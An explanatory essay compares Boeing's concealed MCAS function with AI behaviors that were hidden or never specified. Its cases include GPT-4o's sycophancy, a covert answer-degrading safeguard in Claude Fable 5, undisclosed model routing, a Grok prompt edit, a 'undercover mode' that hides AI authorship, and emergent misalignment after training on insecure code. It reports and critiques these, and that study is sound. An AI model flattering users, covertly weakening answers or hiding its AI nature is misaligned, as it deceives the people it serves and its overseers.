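# Concealed design choices and unforeseen AI behavior, compared through the Boeing MCAS case

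## MCAS, trained AI models and who knows what

A concealed design choice is a behavior that a product's maker specified as a requirement and then withheld from people who needed to know about it. One example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS deliberately and wrote requirements for it, but most of the plane's pilots did not know it existed. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, raise a different problem. Much of their behavior came out of training without anyone having asked for it, and their developers sometimes learn of a behavior only after release, from users. A chatbot user may therefore know as little about a behavior as the pilots knew about MCAS, but the developer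 may not know about it either, whereas Boeing did.

### The two crashes

Boeing mounted the 737 MAX's new engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s to keep them clear of the ground. In this position, when the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher, which risked a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. It read an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle grew too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

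On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and on the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS kept pushing the nose down although the aircraft's angle was normal. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognized the trouble and told the crew to cut the stabilizer's electric power with two switches. The captain's log entry after landing did not mention the switches.

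The next morning another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructs the flight almost second by second from the recorders. MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down for a few seconds and the captain trimmed it back up, while the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist on unreliable airspeed. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The aircraft fell into the Java Sea within 13 minutes of takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had covered MCAS.

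Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. The takeoff was normal, but the left sensor then began to send false readings, and MCAS activated four times. Investigators have disagreed over parts of this second accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) holds that a foreign object, most likely a bird, broke the vane off the sensor. The French investigation agency, the BEA (2023), wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated, but agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about what MCAS contributed.

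The House committee's staff acknowledge that regulators and some airlines knew about MCAS, and a Boeing slide presentation described it to Southwest Airlines in July 2014. But in March 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA eventually agreed, and Boeing did not tell the vast majority of MAX pilots that the function existed. Boeing described MCAS to the airlines on November 10, 2018, twelve days after the first crash. For that reason, the NTSB called the Ethiopian investigators' finding that flight crews had lacked documentation misleading. The airlines, at least, had the information four months before the second crash, but it did not prevent that crash.

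### How a language model gets its behavior

Boeing's engineers could point to the document that required MCAS to push the nose down, but a language model's developers can seldom point to one that requires a particular behavior. They write the code that runs the training, which gradually adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Training has three stages, and a fourth influence on behavior comes in when people use the finished model.

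In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model picks up grammar, facts, French, the ability to imitate legal prose and many prejudices at this stage, because each of them helps it predict the text. The developer's choice of text matters, but nobody writes instructions specifying which habits the model should have.

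Fine-tuning comes next. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains the pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. At this stage, a reviewer can read individual responses and ask who approved them. But the responses are examples rather than rules, and the model may learn patterns from them that their writers didn't intend. If most of the responses happen to open with an apology, the model will probably apologize a lot, though no one decided that it should.

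The next stage is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from reward signals, which OpenAI uses to try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its written rules, and whether users like them. A careful written rule may well lie behind one of these scores, but training changes the model only through the score, which also depends on everything else in the response. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, may have made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model tended to flatter users and endorse whatever they felt, although OpenAI's written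 rules discouraged this.

The system prompt is the fourth influence and the only one that consists of instructions in the ordinary sense. The developer, or a business that builds on the model, places this standing text before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. It does not change the model's weights, and its writers can revise it in minutes. When OpenAI wanted to make GPT-4o less flattering quickly, it edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and began the slower process of restoring the previous model the next day.

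MCAS moved the stabilizer when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the sensor reading was high, because its code contained that step. A model, by contrast, follows even a system prompt only because training has given it a strong tendency to do so, and that tendency can fail.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models toward the principles in the document, but that the models now in use do not yet fully reflect them. A later post, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" because it records the intended behavior and leaves open how training is to produce it. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. That figure is rough, since the test suite uses a small number of scenarios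 to cover as many of the rules as it can, but it is far enough from 100 to matter. Calling a model's behavior "specified" therefore means that someone wrote it down as a requirement or an instruction, not that the model will do it every time.

### Three questions, five states

Any product behavior can be classified by whether someone specified it, whether anyone at the product's maker knows of it, and whether the people it affects have been told.

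Yes-or-no answers to three questions give eight combinations, and three of these drop out. Whoever specifies a behavior knows of it, so no behavior is both specified and unknown to the maker; that removes two combinations. And a maker cannot tell people about something it has not found, which removes a third. (The first step is a little generous to large companies. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX program approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. The rule here is that a company knows what its people wrote down, whether or not the right person ever read it.)

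To illustrate the five remaining states, suppose a home insurer trains its own assistant to answer customers' questions. A real insurer would more likely buy the model from a developer, and then the two makers might know different things.

| State | The insurer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Specified and disclosed | The insurer instructs the assistant never to predict whether a claim will succeed, and a notice beside the chat window tells customers so. |
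| Specified and concealed | The system prompt tells the assistant to steer customers toward repair firms that the insurer owns. Customers never hear of the instruction. |
| Unspecified, detected and not disclosed | Testers find that the assistant gives thinner answers to people who write in broken English. They log the result, and the insurer launches without mentioning it. |
| Unspecified, detected and disclosed | Testers find that the assistant gives way when a customer insists on a wrong reading of the policy. The insurer warns of this in its release notes. |
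| Unspecified and undetected | In very long chats the assistant starts to quote the flood limit from an outdated policy. No test ran that long, and nobody at the insurer has noticed. |

The existence of MCAS belonged in the second row for the pilots of Lion Air 610. The fifth row contains what this reference calls unknown behavior. "Unspecified" covers both behavior that the maker's rules forbid, like GPT-4o's flattery, and behavior that the rules don't address.

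The answers also depend on how one describes the behavior. Boeing specified that MCAS should push the nose down at a steep angle of attack, but not that it should do so repeatedly on a false reading until the crew lost control. A company can therefore know of a function that it specified without having foreseen everything the function will do. The question about telling people must also specify which people. The FAA and Southwest Airlines had heard of MCAS, but line pilots had not. An AI developer might likewise inform a regulator or its business customers but not the people who use the chatbot.

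Behaviors move from one state to another, often without any change to the product. Suppose that in June a clerk who handles complaints spots the wrong flood limit and reports it to the engineers. The assistant's weights are the same as in May, and customers run the same risk of being underinsured, but the behavior is no longer in the last row. If the insurer warns its customers, the behavior moves to the fourth row. If the insurer says nothing, it moves to the third, because an unknown behavior has become a concealed one. It is still not a concealed design choice, since nobody chose it, but that defense weakens with every month that the insurer knowingly leaves the assistant running.

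There is also no obvious point at which silence about a reported error becomes concealment. A single complaint may be the customer's own mistake, and the engineers have to reproduce the error before they can describe it to anyone. A few days of checking looks like diligence, but a year looks like concealment.

When training has taught a model something that conflicts with the *Model Spec*, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model's behavior or the *Model Spec*. Changing the *Model Spec* turns an unspecified behavior into a specified one without changing the model. A maker can also remove information it had already written down for users, as Boeing did with the pilots' manual.

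Several of these states look the same from the outside. A customer whom the assistant keeps sending to one repair firm cannot tell whether the insurer ordered this, whether the firm's name turned up often in the training text, or whether the insurer has known about the pattern since spring. A published specification helps only as far as it is complete. OpenAI publishes its own partly so that people can tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", but it says the public version may not include every detail. In Boeing's case, establishing who had known what took an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

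Some duties depend on what a maker knows. It cannot warn of an error it has not found, for example. Other duties seem to apply before it has found any errors, such as testing a product before selling it, monitoring it afterwards, keeping some means of withdrawing it, and perhaps compensating the people it harms. If every duty depended on knowledge, the makers that looked least for errors would have the fewest duties, and AI developers, which cannot test everything, would have an easy excuse for testing little. The comparison with MCAS therefore raises the question of which duties depend on what the maker knew.

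## Undisclosed instructions and rules in AI products

Some AI makers, like Boeing with the 737 MAX, have put a behavior in writing without telling the people it affected. Four questions help measure how closely such a case matches MCAS: whether the maker specified the behavior, whether it could act on users without their command, whether the maker withheld it from the people who would have to respond, and whether the maker gained from the silence. For MCAS, the answer to all four is yes, and the gain is documented. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS outside the company as part of an older function, because a new one could have meant more certification work and pilot training.

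### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The closest match to MCAS so far dates from June 9, 2026, when Anthropic publicly released its Claude Fable 5 model. The model came with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, known faults and safeguards. One paragraph of the card described a restriction on requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips. When Anthropic detected such a request, it would make the model less effective.

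The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the paragraph to his blog before Anthropic rewrote it. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the prompt that reaches the model, pushing the model's internal state in a chosen direction as it writes ("steering vectors"), and retraining a small share of its weights. Unlike Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which openly passed the request to an older model, the new ones would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

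Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, whereas Boeing had not told most MAX pilots about MCAS before the first crash. But Anthropic concealed each use of the safeguard. A researcher who had read the disclosure still could not tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or was caused by the safeguard, and so had no reason to contest a wrong classification or take the question to another company's model.

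The backlash began within hours of the release, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, published in *Fortune*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, was angrier about the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his site Interconnects, he granted that Anthropic was entitled to use filters that notify users, however frustrating they were.

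A day after the release, Anthropic stopped concealing the restriction and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction itself. According to the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), flagged requests in its apps go to a Claude Opus model and the user sees a notice, while software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defends the remaining restriction because its terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude and because it does not want foreign adversaries to improve their AI at the expense of the United States.

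### Switching users to another model

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute nine months earlier. On September 2, 2025, it announced a system that would route ChatGPT conversations showing "acute distress" to a different model. On September 27, a user on X published evidence that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. This chronology comes from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an investigation by lex-au, a user outside OpenAI.

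Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28. His statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and added that it would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the switching went well beyond cases of acute distress and was obvious only to people who thought to ask. One customer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering. That is a single user's account, but TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found plenty of similar anger on Reddit from paying customers who had picked one model and were getting another.

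OpenAI said it switched models to provide extra care, and the second model may well have been better for a person in distress. OpenAI's benefit from not telling users is harder to identify. People who don't notice a switch won't complain or reword their messages to avoid it, but OpenAI never gave that as a reason.

A second episode followed in February 2026, in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A customer found that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and had a "very different feeling", turned on the tool's logs, and discovered that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. The post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes the log entry. OpenAI's developer documentation explains the switch. *Cyber Safety* warns that OpenAI may reroute requests that its automated detectors flag as risky cybersecurity work, and that the detectors can mistake legitimate work for it. By late April,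 Codex displayed a notice telling users of the switch, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users found a line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

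Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed xAI's openness. In a post that Windows Central reprinted, he wrote that the company does not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks of Grok. This was partly true, since users caught the line because they could see the prompt. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) describes another instruction in the same prompt that told Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin said this kept the prompt from slipping into ordinary answers.

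On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not identify the person responsible, who had bypassed its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten that process and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change, according to a company statement carried by IT-Online.

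If xAI's accounts are accurate, both instructions came from individuals acting without approval, whereas MCAS went through Boeing's normal process up to the program's chief engineer. Grok would then be a weaker match for the MCAS case, but xAI would still be at fault for letting one employee change what its product tells the public.

### Meta's rulebook

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*, Meta had written, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The rules also allowed a chatbot to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than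 white people.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the inclusion of passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children an error, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. In a letter, Senator Markey's office called it "inexplicable" that Meta had ever included them. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and version of the standards to test Meta's explanation, and said he meant to learn who had approved them and how long they had applied.

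Meta's document permitted chatbots to flirt with children but did not instruct them to, and Meta noted that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But trainers who are told to accept a reply have no reason to train it away, so Meta could specify the behavior simply by permitting it. Because the rule guided the people who trained the chatbots, a parent could have read a chatbot's entire system prompt without finding it.

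### How closely the cases match MCAS

| Case | Specified? | Acts without the user's command? | Withheld from those who would respond? | Gain from silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 safeguard | Yes | Yes | Each use, though not its existence | Yes: a quicker release, by Anthropic's account |
| ChatGPT routing | Yes | Yes | Largely: users had to ask | Unclear |
| Codex rerouting | Yes | Yes | At first; a notice came later | Unclear |
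| Grok, February 2025 | By one employee, says xAI | Yes | Weakly: users could read the prompt | Possibly, for Musk's reputation |
| Grok, May 2025 | By someone without authority, says xAI | Yes | Yes | None apparent |
| Meta's standards | As permitted, not required | Sometimes: a chatbot can start to flirt or follow a child's lead | Yes, from parents | It avoided the outcry that publication caused |

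Only the Fable 5 safeguard comes close to a clear yes on all four questions of the test, and its likely harm was a bad answer to an engineer. Meta's rule scores lower but was more dangerous, because it exposed children to harm.

### Instructions with effects that nobody foresaw

The worst of the Grok episodes came in July 2025, after xAI had begun to publish its prompts. Over the July 4 weekend, the company added a public instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Another new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the complaints about it on the morning of July 8.

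At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds the Grok account on X, and the update unexpectedly restored instructions that the company had retired. For 16 hours, these instructions shaped how Grok read and answered posts. Grok made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler until xAI paused its replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes these events based on the company's own account.

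To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it blamed three passages. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. The first is an obvious risk. The other two could pass for ordinary style advice, but in a thread full of abuse, an instruction to reflect a post's tone is close to an instruction to be abusive.

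Musk put part of the blame on Grok's foundation model, the underlying model before any instructions are added. In a July 12 post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not fixed the problem because too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. This explanation and the one that blames the prompt could both be true. Deleting a line from the prompt can stop the behavior even if the material for it came from training, and the same three passages might have made another model merely rude.

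xAI's staff had therefore written the instructions but not the antisemitic posts, a gap like the one between MCAS's requirements and its behavior on a false reading. A concealed instruction can have effects that are unknown even to its author. Publication would have exposed the instruction, and perhaps its risks to an alert reader, but nobody could have read the effects off the page.

Instructions that look harmless can cause trouble too. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added two lines to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, limiting the text between the tool's actions to 25 words and its final responses to 100. *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, in the newsletter workmanshit, reports that Anthropic withdrew the lines four days later and argues that they crippled long programming jobs. The limits can explain only part of what users noticed. Fortune (2026) reported on April 24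 that Anthropic had admitted to performance problems after weeks of implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, so the complaints had begun before Anthropic added the limits.

Similarly, early prototypes of Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguard unexpectedly made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning. The company noticed and fixed the problem before launch. If it hadn't, users would have had no way to connect the failures to the safeguard, because they could not see it. Some instructions exist only because of unforeseen behavior. For example, OpenAI told a model not to mention goblins after training had given it a habit of doing so.

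### Arguments for confidentiality, and the answers

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologized for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard and gave its best reason for having done so. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the safeguard has to withstand many variations, which takes time to get right. Evaders get no such feedback from an invisible safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that honest users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible.

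But Anthropic had made its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visible from the first day, although evasion there could do at least as much damage. A developer can also tell users that a safeguard was triggered without revealing exactly what triggered it. Secrecy also harms people whom a detector flags by mistake, because they receive a weakened answer and have no reason to distrust it. Boeing could not have argued that secrecy prevented evasion, since no pilot was trying to evade MCAS.

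Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code's "harness", the software around the model that instructs it how to use other tools. Fortune (2026) pointed out that competitors could use the code to improve their own products. That is a good reason to keep engineering private, but a weaker reason to hide what a product does to people, as another part of the leaked code illustrates.

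Programmers who read the code found an "undercover mode", which told Claude Code to leave any mention of AI out of its contributions to public software projects. According to finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, it existed only in Anthropic's internal versions, whose users might otherwise have leaked the code names of unreleased models. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* collects objections from critics who saw an AI tool impersonating human developers. Anthropic could have protected the code names and still let the tool identify itself as AI. The mode kept the volunteers who maintain the projects and review contributions uninformed, rather than Claude Code's users.

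System prompts are often hard to keep secret because people can extract them with prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its instructions. When this works, the prompt stays hidden only from users who don't try to get it.

Disclosing hundreds of pages of rules can help users even if few people read them. Most users of Fable 5 did not read its system card, but Willison credits one reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the paragraph about hidden safeguards, and within a day Anthropic had changed its policy for everyone. A notice that appears when a safeguard acts requires even less reading.

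Nondisclosure can also damage the company itself. In the spring of 2026, developers accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. VentureBeat reported the accusation alongside a milder theory that the decline was a side effect of limited capacity. In the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, customers allege that a smaller model answers under a larger one's name. The allegation is unconfirmed, but a company that has quietly switched models before will find it harder to rebut.

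Some developers now publish a good deal more than the law requires. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a counterpart called Claude's constitution. Meta's rulebook was closer to a working manual. Willison (2025) found its contents grim and its confidentiality understandable, but regretted that such working documents stay private because they are among the best guides to how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

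Published prompts are useful only if they match the ones in use, and in July 2025 Grok was also running on instructions that xAI thought it had retired. Published prompts also leave out most of what shapes a model. After xAI's apology, The Decoder noted that outsiders still knew little about Grok's training data or the methods xAI used to align it. In early July anyone could read the new line about politically incorrect claims, but outsiders could not tell how Grok's training would determine the way it followed that line.

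## How training produces behavior that nobody specified

Training can give a model habits that appear in no instruction, published or secret. A reward signal scores a whole response, so a developer who rewards one quality, such as a playful tone, also reinforces whatever else the high-scoring responses have in common. If an unrelated feature is slightly more common in those responses than in the rest, the model will produce more of it.

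### How a small bonus multiplies a rare habit

A model that chased scores at any price could end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, and averages this over the new model's responses. A penalty weight, written β, sets how much the departure costs. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximize

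average reward − β × KL divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, which requires that reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the standard result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full:

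new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results are scaled to add up to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Practical training methods only approximate it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the form is the same whether the rewards come from people's preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

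Because the reward sits in an exponent, small differences in score can have large effects. Suppose a developer scores answers for playfulness from 0 to 1, with a penalty weight of 0.05. The starting model uses a creature metaphor in 5 of every 1,000 answers. Nobody asked for creatures, but an answer with a creature happens to score 0.1 higher than an equally playful answer without one. The formula turns that bonus into a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The 5 creature answers now count as 37, against 995 others, so their share is 37 / (37 + 995), or 3.6%. Creature metaphors have become about seven times as common, while the average playfulness score has gone up, as the developer wanted.

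If the developer then fine-tunes its next model on the new model's answers, the next model learns to imitate them, including the creatures, so it starts at 36 per 1,000 instead of 5. Applying the same reward signal again would multiply that higher rate.

| Model | Creature answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 36 |
| After reuse and a second round | 215 |
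| After reuse and a third round | 670 |

The example is simplified, since a new model need not copy the old rate exactly and somebody would presumably notice before the third round. But it shows why removing the signal may come too late. If the developer removes it after the first round but still reuses the answers, the next model starts at 36.

The creature answers in this example score higher on average, but a habit can grow even when its answers don't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a habit grows exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than those that don't, where β is the penalty weight. A few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose that answers correcting a user's mistake all score 0.5. Of the answers that agree with the mistake, nine in ten score 0.4 and one in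 ten, unusually charming, scores 1.0. Agreement averages only 0.46, so a developer who compared average scores would expect training to discourage it. With a penalty weight of 1, it does so slightly, but with a weight of 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about fifteenfold.

Shapira and colleagues also analyze a simpler method, in which the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If answers that mention a creature always score highest, keeping the best of four raises the rate in the example from 5 to about 20 per 1,000. In both methods the reward amplifies what the starting model already does occasionally, so it would not produce creatures if the starting model never mentioned them.

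However, the formula treats each prompt separately. If the bonus applied only to users who had asked for a playful tone, the formula would predict no change for anyone else. A real model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so adjusting them for one group of users can change the answers that other users get.

### OpenAI's goblins

Both effects appear in a habit that OpenAI's models developed in 2025, which the company describes in its post *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at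 the time, and it concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations the creatures came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt describing a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fad would have spread more evenly across responses.

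The instruction to use playful language in the Nerdy prompt explains some of this, but the prompt did not mention goblins. OpenAI then used its coding tool Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This preference corresponds to the 0.1 bonus in the example, although OpenAI has not published its size.

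The signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. The habit could then spread further through reuse, because rewarded outputs contained the tic, the model produced it more often, and some of the model's outputs became fine-tuning data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

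The concentration in one personality, the bias in one reward signal and the parallel rise elsewhere fit together well. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without that signal, but OpenAI does not describe doing this. How much each step contributed therefore remains uncertain.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and one version of GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

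The public came across that instruction before OpenAI explained it. In April 2026, OpenAI posted code for Codex CLI, its command-line tool, on GitHub. The code included more than 3,500 words of base instructions for GPT-5.5, which stated the ban on creatures twice, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Willison (2026) posted the wording on April 28. It told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo guessed in *Never Talk About Goblins* that the line was correcting an earlier addiction. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), reasoned that system prompts are usually as short as possible,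 so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the ban. OpenAI published its explanation the day after Willison's post.

Some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The prompt therefore mainly revealed that OpenAI knew of the habit and thought it worth suppressing. For more than five months, OpenAI had known about this behavior, which nobody had specified, without disclosing it. Little harm came of that, and OpenAI's post included a command for running Codex without the ban.

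### Insecure code and hostile answers

A goblin is a plausible by-product of a playful style, but Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much odder by-product when they trained models to write unsafe code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the responses did not warn of them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis, advocated enslaving humans or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had been in the training examples. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", where "misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended.

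*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two important controls from the experiment. One model was trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither became hostile. The first result showed that programming examples alone did not cause the change. The second suggested that the flaws alone did not cause it either, and that it mattered whether the assistant was inserting them without the user's knowledge.

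Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model misbehaved about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how widely the change had spread.

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts, GPT-4o again became misaligned. They also trained 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, twice each from different random starting points. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.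 Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable artifact of overtraining.

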